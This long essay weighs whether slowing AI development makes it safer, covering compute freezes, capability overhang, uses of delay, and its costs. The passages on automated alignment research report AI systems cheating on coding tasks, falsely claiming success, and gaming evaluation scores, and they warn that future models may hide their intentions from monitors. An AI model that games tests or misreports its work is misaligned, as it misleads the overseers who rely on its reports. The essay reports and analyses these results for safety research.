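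The effect would be larger if she had rare skills, if the company could not fill her job, or if many people acted together. If the company lost a tenth of its research capacity for the whole period, arrival would be about five weeks later. But replacing a tenth of its staff is much harder than replacing one person, so hiring replacements would offset a smaller share of that delay.

Mechanize's founders are right that most individuals can hardly change the date. However, people who expect powerful AI to affect everyone alive may still care about a change of 17 minutes. They would usually do better to look for choices with larger effects, such as decisions about a company's budget or a country's rules.

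### If compute stopped growing

A compute freeze, in which the largest training runs stay at their current size, is one of the larger interventions people propose. Suppose that compute would otherwise have grown fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute would have grown 15-fold a year, and 15⁵-fold in five years. With compute frozen, efficiency alone has to provide the same total growth:

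years needed = 5 × ln 15 / ln 3 ≈ 12.3

Progress that was due in five years therefore takes a little over 12 years. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, it takes about 9.5 years. The table repeats the calculation for several estimates of algorithmic progress, assuming in every case that compute grew fivefold a year before the freeze.

| Estimate | Growth in efficiency a year | Time needed for five years' progress |
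|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 15.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3-fold | 12.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 9.5 years |
| Epoch AI's essayist | 10-fold | 8.5 years |

A freeze achieves less when methods improve faster. If they improved 50-fold a year, the top of the essayist's range, a freeze would still add about two years, provided that everyone complied and progress did not jump when the freeze ended.

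These figures assume that methods would keep improving at the old rate without more compute. If much of the gain comes from using existing methods at larger scale, a freeze would stop that part immediately. New methods might also become harder to find, because researchers discover what works by trial and error, which takes compute. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most of the clever ideas of the past would not have happened if experiments had stayed expensive. Some ideas also look unimpressive in small tests and prove useful only in large ones.

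Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model an extreme case in which the compute available for experiments is all that drives algorithmic progress. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can do at a given reliability. When they apply the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

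METR's newer measurements have made those dates look late, but the proportional relationship could still hold. If it does, a complete freeze would make algorithmic progress fade towards zero, and the wait would be far longer than 12 years. The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues found that larger AI models of the same design can do longer tasks, in roughly the proportion they expected. This supports their assumption about what compute does in training, but it does not show that researchers need ever more compute to make discoveries. The model also assumes there is no loop in which AI researchers improve AI without extra chips.

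In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used to build two leading models and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. Half could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight advanced chips.

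The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Someone can invent a method on a few chips even if it becomes valuable only on thousands, and Barnett counted innovations regardless of how much each was worth. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), improvements that work without much compute gave gains of up to 3.5-fold, but the most valuable ones depended on compute. During a freeze, researchers would probably keep having ideas while the gains from those ideas grew more slowly. The 12.3-year figure would be too short if this effect is strong, and too long if automated research makes discoveries much faster than people have.

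### Safety work that also speeds up AI

Some safety research makes AI more capable or more useful. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method as a step towards getting AI to do what people want. It also made language models much better products, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. Critics say the method therefore attracted money and attention that sped up the whole field.

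Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method as a researcher at OpenAI, defended the work in a 2023 post. He argued that safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so they probably cause only a small part of its progress. He also argued that companies would have adopted human feedback as it became more valuable to them, and that holding it back might have hidden what the models could do and led to a more sudden jump later.

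His argument about replaceability is strong in this case, because any company selling a chatbot has a reason to make it follow instructions. His argument from the small size of the safety field is weaker. It concerns the average effect of safety research, so it can't refute critics who singled out this method because they think its effect was unusually large.

It can also be hard to tell whether work counts as safety research. In their 2024 paper "Safetywashing", Richard Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise closely with general capability and training compute. A team could therefore raise its safety score just by building a more capable model. The correlation suggests that work aimed at such benchmarks adds little safety beyond what companies would have produced anyway by improving their models, though it does not show that safety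 research has made AI arrive sooner. Research on problems that do not shrink as models improve is harder to replace and probably affects the date less.

### Publishing, joining and launching

The effect of publishing a discovery depends on who learns from it. If a university publishes a better training method, the leading company can use it at once and the frontier moves faster. If the leading company publishes a method it already uses, the companies behind it gain most. Grace suggests that AI companies could slow their competitors by publishing less, and that journals could certify a result and record who found it first without releasing the details. In the 1940s, the physicist Leó Szilárd and others similarly arranged for journals to delay nuclear physics papers so that the research would not help Germany.

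Openness could also slow AI development. In Gan's model, companies slow down when they publish every finding immediately, since none of them can get ahead by going faster. In practice, companies usually publish late and leave things out, so a company would still gain by racing. Someone who publishes a single useful method today probably speeds AI up slightly.

Some people who are worried about AI join frontier companies anyway. One reason is to learn skills they can later use in safety research, and another is to be present when the company makes an important decision. Grace finds both reasons plausible but doubts the second. If superhuman AI would pursue harmful goals no matter who switched it on, the good intentions of the people in the room would make little difference unless they refused to switch it on. She would still "pay a lot to be in the room to try".

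A product launch can have a larger effect than any single researcher, because it can change how much investors spend. Suppose a popular product leads them to pay for 10 percent more research compute throughout the takeoff period. Gan's formula implies that powerful AI would then arrive about 16 days earlier. If the investors would have spent the same money six months later anyway, the launch brings arrival forward by only about four days. Nobody can observe what investors would have done without the launch, so any estimate will remain rough. The launch may also have effects that the formula does not include, such as inspiring people to found rival companies.

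### When holding back costs more than it gains

Some people who worry about AI risk think their colleagues give too much weight to timelines. In their view, researchers may withhold useful safety results, or avoid the companies where they could do the most good, for a delay of minutes. They think researchers should ask only whether their work makes AI safer and ignore its effect on the date.

The usual reply is that more time helps make AI safer, so a researcher who ignores how her work affects the date leaves out part of the answer. She can count a tiny effect as tiny, but some effects are not tiny, since people have founded AI companies partly in the hope of making the technology safer.

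Both sides could settle many cases by measuring a project's harm and benefit in the same unit. Suppose that a month of delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, and that a safety project lowers it by a tenth of a point. The project is then worth doing unless it brings powerful AI forward by more than six days. According to Gan's formula, it would have to raise research capacity by almost 2 percent for the whole takeoff period to do that. Very few safety projects could have such a large effect, so with these numbers the objection is usually right. If a month of delay instead lowered the chance of catastrophe by five points, the limit would fall to about 14 hours, and many more projects would be in doubt.

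If somebody else would have found a method within three months, publishing it now brings forward both its safety benefits and its contribution to AI progress by at most three months. A researcher who argues on these grounds that publishing does no harm can therefore claim less credit for making AI safer.

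## Whether progress held back now returns as a jump later

Slowing AI helps only if the delay lasts. The persistence premise is that progress held back now will not return as a jump once the limit is lifted. Opponents expect a slowdown to build up an overhang of unused capacity, such as idle chips or untried methods. AI would then advance faster and more dangerously after the slowdown than it would have without one.

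Zach Stein-Perlman compares two extreme cases in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. In the first, companies return to the old trend as soon as a pause ends, so after a two-year pause, two years' worth of progress arrives at once. In the second, they continue at the old rate from where they stopped, so each later advance comes two years late. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where. It would help to know how good a model someone could have trained in 2018 with GPT-4's training compute. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, companies mainly lack chips and can catch up quickly once they have them. If it would have been much worse, they also need methods and experience that take years to acquire.

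A jump also requires the limit to end suddenly or someone to evade it. If governments loosened the limit a little each year and companies could not evade it, capacity might build up without anyone being able to use it all at once.

### What can pile up

The term once had a narrower meaning. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses it for when enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody writes the software. Developers could then quickly run many copies of one system, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run it on about eight, in which case the training chips could run more than a thousand copies.

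An overhang can develop without any limit on AI. In arguments about slowing, though, the term usually means capacity that a limit leaves unused, and the kind of capacity that builds up depends on what the limit restricts.

| What piles up | Limit on training runs | Limit on chip production | Limit on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, if companies keep buying them | No | Partly, since the next discovery will have more chips to run on |
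| Untried methods | Yes, if they need large training runs | Partly, for the same reason | No, unless people may study methods but not use them |
| Unspent money | Partly, since companies can spend it on chips | Yes, but new factories take years to build | Partly, since companies can spend it on chips |

During a pause on training, companies would usually keep their chips busy running finished models for customers, and they could switch them to training the day the pause ended. A limit on chip production carries much less risk of a jump, because companies can't spend their savings on chips that haven't been made. Stein-Perlman thinks the overhang objection clearly does not apply to measures that make compute more expensive or slow the spread of ideas.

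Chess shows how much capacity better methods can unlock in existing hardware. The supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern chess program Stockfish reaches the same playing strength on a desktop computer from 1994. But programmers took many years to find those methods, so this example is weak evidence about how suddenly the capacity would come into use.

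A rule that let people invent methods but not use them would be riskier. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until about 2040, companies would publish new algorithms and a consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that anyone who broke the agreement could use all the banned methods almost immediately, on chips accumulated over years, and might have superintelligence within a week. More companies and countries would also become able to do this during the 2030s.

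### The case for arriving sooner

Some people therefore argue that it would be safer for AI to arrive early. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI said that people and institutions adjust better to a gradual transition than to a sudden one. In a passage that *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* reproduces, the company said many of its staff thought "the safest quadrant" combined early arrival with slow progress afterwards. If powerful AI came before the world had built up a large stock of chips, it would have less spare compute to improve with. OpenAI also thought that an early arrival would make coordination easier.

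Anyone who accepts this argument is trading some of the early years before powerful AI for more months close to its arrival, when researchers can experiment on systems like the dangerous ones and governments can see what they are regulating.

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) applies the argument to a pause. She expects governments to stop training runs but not hardware research, because chips have many other uses. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every two and a half years. At that rate it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause, and companies could use all of it as soon as the pause ended. She argues that lifting the pause gradually would only partly help, because the hardware available for training would still improve faster than without a pause. She also doubts that politicians would design the schedule carefully. In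 her view, almost all the risk from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps that leave developers no time to notice and correct a fault. Matthew Barnett adds in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that the jump is likely to grow with the length of the pause.

At Belrose's rate, a short pause would have a small effect, since chips would become only about 1.3 times as cost-effective in a year. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* calculated a 64-fold gain after three years by assuming three generations of chips, each four times better than the last, but at Belrose's rate the gain would be 2.3-fold. Training compute has grown roughly fourfold a year since the early 2010s, much faster than either chip quality or price can explain, because companies have also spent more. The size of a jump after a short pause would therefore depend mainly on whether companies kept buying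 chips while they waited.

### What has happened since 2023

OpenAI's argument works best if the supply of chips grows regardless of what AI companies do, but supply also responds to demand. Commenters on the post about OpenAI's statement pointed out that Altman, the company's chief executive, later tried to raise money for chip manufacturing, which would add to the overhang he had warned about. Another commenter observed that in 2023 companies could still afford far more compute than they had. If powerful AI had arrived then, they could have scaled it up quickly by spending more.

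METR's measurements show that progress has sped up since then, although the argument suggests it should have slowed. On the other hand, researchers have been able to study a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last, which is the gradual experience OpenAI wanted. These events are evidence against the claim that moving fast uses up the overhang, but they don't show whether a pause would create one, because nobody can observe what would have followed a pause in 2023.

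OpenAI's statement also said that companies would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures". If the automation of AI research is such a juncture, someone who accepted the 2023 case for speed could consistently support slowing down now.

### Overhang in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs, drawn from a database of 135 entries and 21 other case studies. The author looked for steady progress, a halt with an outside cause such as war or regulation, and then a rapid return to the old trend because the technology's inputs had improved in the meantime. The search found no good example.

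The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft. Once private buyers could get them, the record rose extremely fast for two years, then stalled again without quite reaching the old trend. Progress in fibre-optic cables paused and then recovered rapidly, which looks even more like overhang on a graph, but the cause was technical, because the next generation needed three design changes at once. Americans drank less after Prohibition ended than before it began, which gives no sign that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper to make. A forum discussion of the search considered the US navy between the world wars as another possible case, but the other great powers' navies showed no such pattern.

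The search is weaker evidence about AI than readers might infer from the number of graphs, because governments have rarely halted a technology, let its main input keep improving, and then removed every restriction. Land speed racing roughly fits that description, and it did show a partial jump. A comment on AI Impacts' blog makes the related objection that progress in most technologies depends mainly on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may mainly need compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause.

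AI Impacts' explanations for the missing examples may be more useful than the count. One is that governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, American scientists suspended experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference replaced the suspension with strict guidelines the next year, and the rules are still tighter than they were before 1974. Another explanation is that a ban drives away investors and staff, and the staff take longer to return than the investors.

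AI companies also buy a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a pause could reduce the demand that pays for better ones, whereas racing drivers had no effect on the market for jet engines. This reply was probably stronger in 2023 than it is now. Companies now earn far more from running finished models, so they would have good reason to keep buying chips during a pause on training. The AI Futures Project's version of a pause would require companies to use all their compute to serve customers.

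Catching up also takes practice. Stein-Perlman expects a very large training run to go better if the company did one a tenth of the size the year before. AI progress also brings in revenue, staff and research tools that produce further progress, and a pause interrupts all of these. The stronger this feedback loop is, the more a company loses by pausing.

### What a year's extra chips can do

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates what a company could do with chips that accumulated during a pause. As in his earlier model, the company at full speed spends half its compute on capability research, and its total compute quadruples every year. If it starts a year late, it has four times as many chips, and the quantity it would originally have used for research is now only an eighth of the total. In symbols,

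x₀e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u)

where x₀ is the original research share, K is total compute, G is its growth rate, τ is how late the company starts, and u is the time since it started. With an eighth of its compute, the company can repeat the original path exactly, reaching every level of capability 12 months late. Gan calls this a replay.

The replay frees 37.5 percent of the company's compute. If the company leaves that share in capability research, it has four times the original research compute and initially moves twice as fast. If it instead adds that share to the 5 percent it already spends on safety, safety researchers get 34 times as many chips as they would have had at the same stage of the original path. Gan assumes steeply diminishing returns, so his formula implies that safety knowledge would build up only about twice as fast.

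| Path | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the advance | Powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 50 percent | 18 months | Month 18 |
| 12-month pause, then a fast restart | 50 percent | 11.2 months | Month 23.2 |
| 12-month pause, then a replay | 12.5 percent | 18 months | Month 30 |

Companies can thus use the same chips to restart quickly, causing the jump that opponents fear, or to do the safety research that advocates want. Competition would push them towards the fast restart unless a rule limited the share of their chips that they used for capability research after the pause. Such a rule would answer Belrose's objection to lifting a pause gradually, because companies would develop AI no faster than on the original path, however many chips they owned. However, regulators would have to enforce it, and the AI Futures Project doubts that they can reliably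 tell safety research from capability research.

Gan assumes that compute grows just as fast during a pause. If compute only doubled during that year and then returned to its old growth rate, the fast restart would finish at month 26.4 instead of 23.2 under the same formula.

### When catching up cancels the gain

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates the claim that a pause does net harm from the claim that it helps less than one might naively expect. By Gan's numbers, a 12-month pause followed by a fast restart delays powerful AI by only 5.2 months, which supports the second claim. For the pause to do net harm, the time it removes near the end has to be worth more than the time it adds earlier.

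In Gan's scenario without a pause, the company reaches the halfway point of the takeoff period's capability gain at month 15.1 and completes the second half in 2.9 months. With a pause and fast restart, it reaches the halfway point at month 21.1 and completes the second half in 2.1 months. The pause adds six months before the halfway point and removes about 0.8 of a month after it, so overhang cancels the benefit if a month in the second half is worth more than about seven and a half months before it. After a three-year pause with the same growth in compute, the second half would take little more than three weeks. That fits Barnett's warning about long pauses, though such a pause would also add almost two years before the halfway point.

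Rapid advances may also be dangerous in themselves. Gan finds that the 12-month pause and fast restart lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the company spends less time operating dangerous models as capabilities rise. This result assumes that each advance is equally dangerous however quickly it happens, and Gan acknowledges that catching up could add risk if rapid advances are more dangerous.

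The worst case is an 18-month pause after which AI capabilities jump straight to where they would have been without it. Powerful AI would arrive on its original date, and safety researchers would have spent the whole pause studying a model that never improved. For that to happen, companies would have to keep buying chips throughout the pause, governments would have to lift every restriction at the same time, and very large training runs would have to succeed without the smaller ones that normally come first.

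## Whether extra time makes AI safer

The argument that slowing AI development makes it safer assumes that people can use the extra time to reduce the risks. A lasting slowdown makes powerful AI arrive later, but the delay alone does not make it less dangerous. If a company spent a one-year delay only selling its existing models, its next model would be about as risky as it would have been without the delay. Amodei writes that the question about slowing down was always what anyone would do with the extra time.

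### How much protection a month buys

Safety productivity is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Gan defines it through the hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet. In his model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, and each addition of a fixed size halves the hazard of every later AI model. The fewer months of research it takes to halve the hazard, the higher the productivity.

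Suppose that developing powerful AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and that a company first spends m extra months on safety research. The chance falls to

1 − e^(−1.386 × 2^(−m/d))

where d is the number of months per halving and 1.386 is the total hazard that corresponds to a 75 percent chance. The table gives the result for one extra year.

| Months of research per halving | Share of the hazard left after a year | Chance of catastrophe |
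|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 percent | 8 percent |
| 6 | 25 percent | 29 percent |
| 12 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 48 | 84 percent | 69 percent |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, because nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard. Gan's scenario is near the top row, with a halving every 2.9 months if a company puts all its compute into safety. But he got that number by fitting his model to the AI Futures Project's judgments. The table also favors delay, because it assumes that the extra year is itself safe and that everything learned still applies to much stronger models.

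A regulator who doesn't know how productive safety research is can easily promise too much. In Gan's scenario, the regulator promises to keep the hazard near or below 1 percent a month and to delay AI by at most a year, which allows 30 months for the whole takeoff period. Meeting the limit requires halving the final model's hazard 5.8 times, which takes about 17 months of research with all the company's compute. If research is half as productive as Gan assumes, it takes 34 months, which is longer than the 30 allowed, so no rule would let the regulator keep both promises.

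### What the time could be used for

Amodei wants the extra time for alignment, interpretability, testing and "operational excellence", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In a longer list that Mowshowitz reprints, Drake Thomas of Anthropic says he would also like stronger controls on models, practice for outside auditors, detailed investigations of individual incidents, and better preparation for biological attacks.

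More money can speed up some of this work, but other parts take time regardless of spending. The table gives a rough classification.

| Use of the time | Needs calendar time? | Needs more researchers and chips? | Needs stronger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment methods | Partly, for long experiments | Yes | Partly |
| Inspecting models from inside | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Outside testing | Partly, for practice | Yes | No, but each new model needs new tests |
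| Defenses in society | Yes | Yes | Partly, since AI can help find weaknesses |
| Law and treaties | Yes | No | No |

The case for extra calendar time is clearest in politics. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that democracies need time to debate and pass laws, and that institutions and cultures adapt slowly to new technology. They find it implausible that better machine learning could by itself produce an agreement between the US and China, or keep AI away from people who would misuse it.

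Society's defenses also take time to put in place. An AI might find a flaw in hospital software and write a fix in an hour, but the hospital still has to test and install it. Hammond complains that defenders had little time to prepare for freely downloadable models with the hacking skills of Claude Mythos.

Outside testing depends more on access and staff than on extra time. Anthropic promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Amodei wrote in November that the evaluators had started. Such access requires a company's consent more than a slowdown. But evaluators also need practice, and they will get little if a company replaces each model before they finish testing it.

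### Whether safety research depends on stronger models

Many opponents of slowing AI believe safety research advances mainly because AI does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject the idea of a race, set out this objection in detail. Researchers ultimately need to align systems at least as capable as people, and it is often unclear whether findings from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones. Stronger models can also do safety research themselves. If both points are right, slowing AI also slows safety work, and the world may reach each dangerous level of capability no better prepared.

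One reply is that faster development leaves less time to learn from each generation of models. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them.

Suppose a company builds four models in turn, and its researchers learn 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of safety knowledge a month from them. If they spend three months on each model, they have 45 units after a year. If they spend six months on each, they have only 18 units after a year, because they have worked with just the two weakest models. This is the slowdown in safety research that the objection predicts. But by the time they finish with the fourth model, they have 90 units, twice as many as they would have after the same model at the faster pace. If danger depends on how capable the models are, how much the researchers know at each level of capability matters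 more than how much they know by a given date.

The reply is weaker if researchers learn most of what they can from a model soon after it appears. If they learned only a fifth as much in the second three months with each model as in the first three, the slower company would end with 54 units instead of 90. It would have doubled the time to learn 20 percent more. If they learned nothing in the extra months, the objection would be right about this kind of research. So the dispute depends largely on how much researchers can still learn from existing models.

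Some safety research had to wait for stronger models. Amodei says the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers could not have observed GPT-4 doing what OpenAI's 1,200 agents did in July. Newer models also misbehave in ways that researchers can count. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples.

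But earlier research was more useful than the comparison with bacteria suggests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to correct faults in other models. The agents relied heavily on published methods. Of their attempts to stop models agreeing with users' false beliefs, 98 percent built on a technique from 2023. Their attempts to stop models seeking power mostly used another method from 2023, and their attempts to protect against harmful requests used one from 2024. An extra year of research in 2023 might therefore have produced more methods that are useful now, even if it could not have revealed how a swarm of agents behaves.

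Researchers can also still learn a great deal from existing models. OpenAI could have discovered its models' shared message board months earlier just by paying closer attention to the models it already had. This supports Amodei's description of current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Gan takes Amodei to mean that safety researchers achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones. He finds this encouraging but points out that it gives regulators no number to work with.

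### Safety research done by AI

The other part of the objection is that slowing AI development delays AI systems that would be better at safety research. Existing systems would still be available during a pause, so the harm from the delay depends on how much they can already do.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on how people might supervise AI that is smarter than they are. A small model stood in for the people and a larger one for the smarter AI. The small model judged which of two chatbot answers was better, and the larger model learned from those judgments, many of which were wrong. The larger model's score ranged from 0, if it did no better than the small model, to 1, if it did as well as it would have after learning from correct judgments.

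Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and closed 23 percent of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and that of a perfectly taught student. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and closed 97 percent of the gap at a cost of about $18,000. These figures are shares of the gap, although IFP calls them performance improvements of 23 and 97 percent. If the teacher were right 60 percent of the time and a perfectly taught student 80 percent, the researchers' method would bring the student to about 65 percent and Claude's method to about 79 percent.

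The comparison somewhat favours the agents because, according to Wen, Qiu and colleagues in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they could use the researchers' code and submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while another worked on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own production system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The company thinks this may be because the early trial tested only one idea with a simple scoring method.

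Chen and colleagues' study is broader. They chose ten failures that researchers can already measure:

- agreeing with a user's false belief
- deception
- complying with disguised harmful requests
- obeying instructions hidden in documents
- seeking power
- making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- exploiting a flawed goal instead of doing what the user wants
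- hiding uncertainty

For each of the ten failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect behavior that it closed, averaged over three to five tests so that the score was zero if any test showed no improvement. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly harmed the model's general abilities. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best-scoring methods also improved results on an extra test that the agents never saw.

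The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. But each person had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its result, whereas the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic's chart shows the agents closing 85 percent of the gap and people closing 20 percent. The figure for people is an average of six, and the company says the agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents could search for promising methods and people could refine them.

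In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This result is the most relevant to the hope that each generation of AI can align the next. However, Sonnet 5 was working to raise the model's score on that same audit, which covered only the ten failures, and the two models were just two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

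These studies weaken the objection that safety research has to wait for stronger models, because existing AI did the research and most of the models it studied were small. The studies also give people who want faster progress a reason to expect safety research to speed up along with everything else.

Whether safety keeps up with capability depends partly on how long experiments take. Chen and colleagues allowed about 30 minutes of training per method, so their agents could test many ideas in two days. They warn that harder failures may appear only when an AI works for days, and that safety could then improve more slowly than capability. If each test took a week, five agents working in parallel would need 30 weeks for 150 attempts. More chips would let them run more tests at once, but they would still have to wait for each round of results before planning the next.

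### Why a solved test may not mean a safe model

In all of these experiments, the agents could tell from a score whether they were succeeding. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that the most important parts of alignment research have no such score. A company cannot safely test whether a powerful model would seize control by giving it the chance to. It has to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the model it wants to use.

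Combining the results is also difficult. Suppose ten tests would each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If they all miss the same models, the chance is still one in ten. AI-generated research may be especially prone to this problem, because copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes.

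Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI's errors to be harder for people to catch. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Later work exposes such errors in most sciences, but in alignment a company might discover them only after putting a dangerous model into use.

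This argument about future research does not establish how often such errors would occur, but small versions of the problem appeared in the experiments. In the earlier Anthropic study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it bypassed the teacher and told the larger model to choose that answer. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not do so.

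Stronger models could also fail in rare or new ways that today's tests do not cover, which would leave the agents with no test results to improve. Chen and colleagues checked their methods on models up to 4.7 times larger, but did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Extra research could even do harm if many good results persuaded a company to use a model it would otherwise have held back.

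A slowdown would improve safety mainly if people used the time to check the research. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing good tests. If so, letting agents produce ten times as many results would add little safety unless people also became better at judging the results.

### Whether companies would use the time for safety

Gan's scenario assumes that a company running at full speed devotes 50 percent of its compute to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. If these shares are roughly right, a company could double its safety compute by shifting another 5 percent of its total compute to safety, without slowing down much. Opponents of a slowdown can fairly ask why companies shouldn't do that first.

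Devoting more compute to safety may be a poor substitute for taking more time. In Gan's scenario, increasing safety's share of compute makes knowledge grow faster, but each further increase helps less. He assumed those diminishing returns, and if that assumption is too pessimistic, a larger share could achieve much of what a delay would. A company could also increase the share and delay.

A slowdown with no rule about how companies use their chips could produce very little safety research, because companies do not always provide the resources they promise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI broke a commitment to give its superintelligence alignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured. The company disbanded the team in 2024. Under the simplest pause in the AI Futures Project's list, all computing power would go to customers, leaving researchers with time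 but hardly any chips for experiments.

The ability to slow down can be valuable even if the extra time teaches researchers little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that much safety research aims to find out whether a model is dangerous. Finding out is of little use to a company that cannot then stop, and a company in a race may feel unable to act on a bad result even when its tests are good.

The companies that paused some of their training in 2026 could provide rare evidence about what extra time achieves by publishing what their safety staff did in those weeks, which faults they found, and whether they would have found them without the pause. Such a report would show whether the time went into safety work at all, though not how much that work reduced the hazard.

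### One year or many

Amodei believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence.

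People who disagree about how long a slowdown should last may be aiming at different levels of risk. In Gan's model, halving the hazard twice lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 29 percent, which is a large reduction but still not safe. Getting to 1 percent takes about seven halvings, or 21 months of research if each takes three months and seven years if each takes twelve. Two people who agree about the danger at full speed and want to reach 1 percent can therefore still disagree by more than five years about how long a slowdown should last. Even seven years may be too short, because researchers will probably start with the failures they can measure, and each later halving would then take longer than the one before.

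## What delay costs

Slowing AI development to make it safer also delays whatever benefits powerful AI could bring. Arguments for slowing down assume that the added safety is worth more than what people lose by waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If powerful AI could prevent most of those deaths, a one-year delay could result in about as many deaths as the Second World War.

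*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, develops this objection in the most detail. It takes the person-affecting view, which judges a choice only by its effects on people who already exist. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, to which many writers compare it, because people who refuse the risk will still die of disease or old age within a few decades.

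### From 40 years to 1,400

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, where about 7 people in 10,000 die each year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

Suppose that launching superintelligence now kills everyone with probability x and otherwise brings these longer lives. Launching then raises life expectancy if

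(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If AI only extends the average remaining life to 60 years, the same calculation gives 33 percent. If those 60 years are also twice as good as life today, the limit rises to 67 percent.

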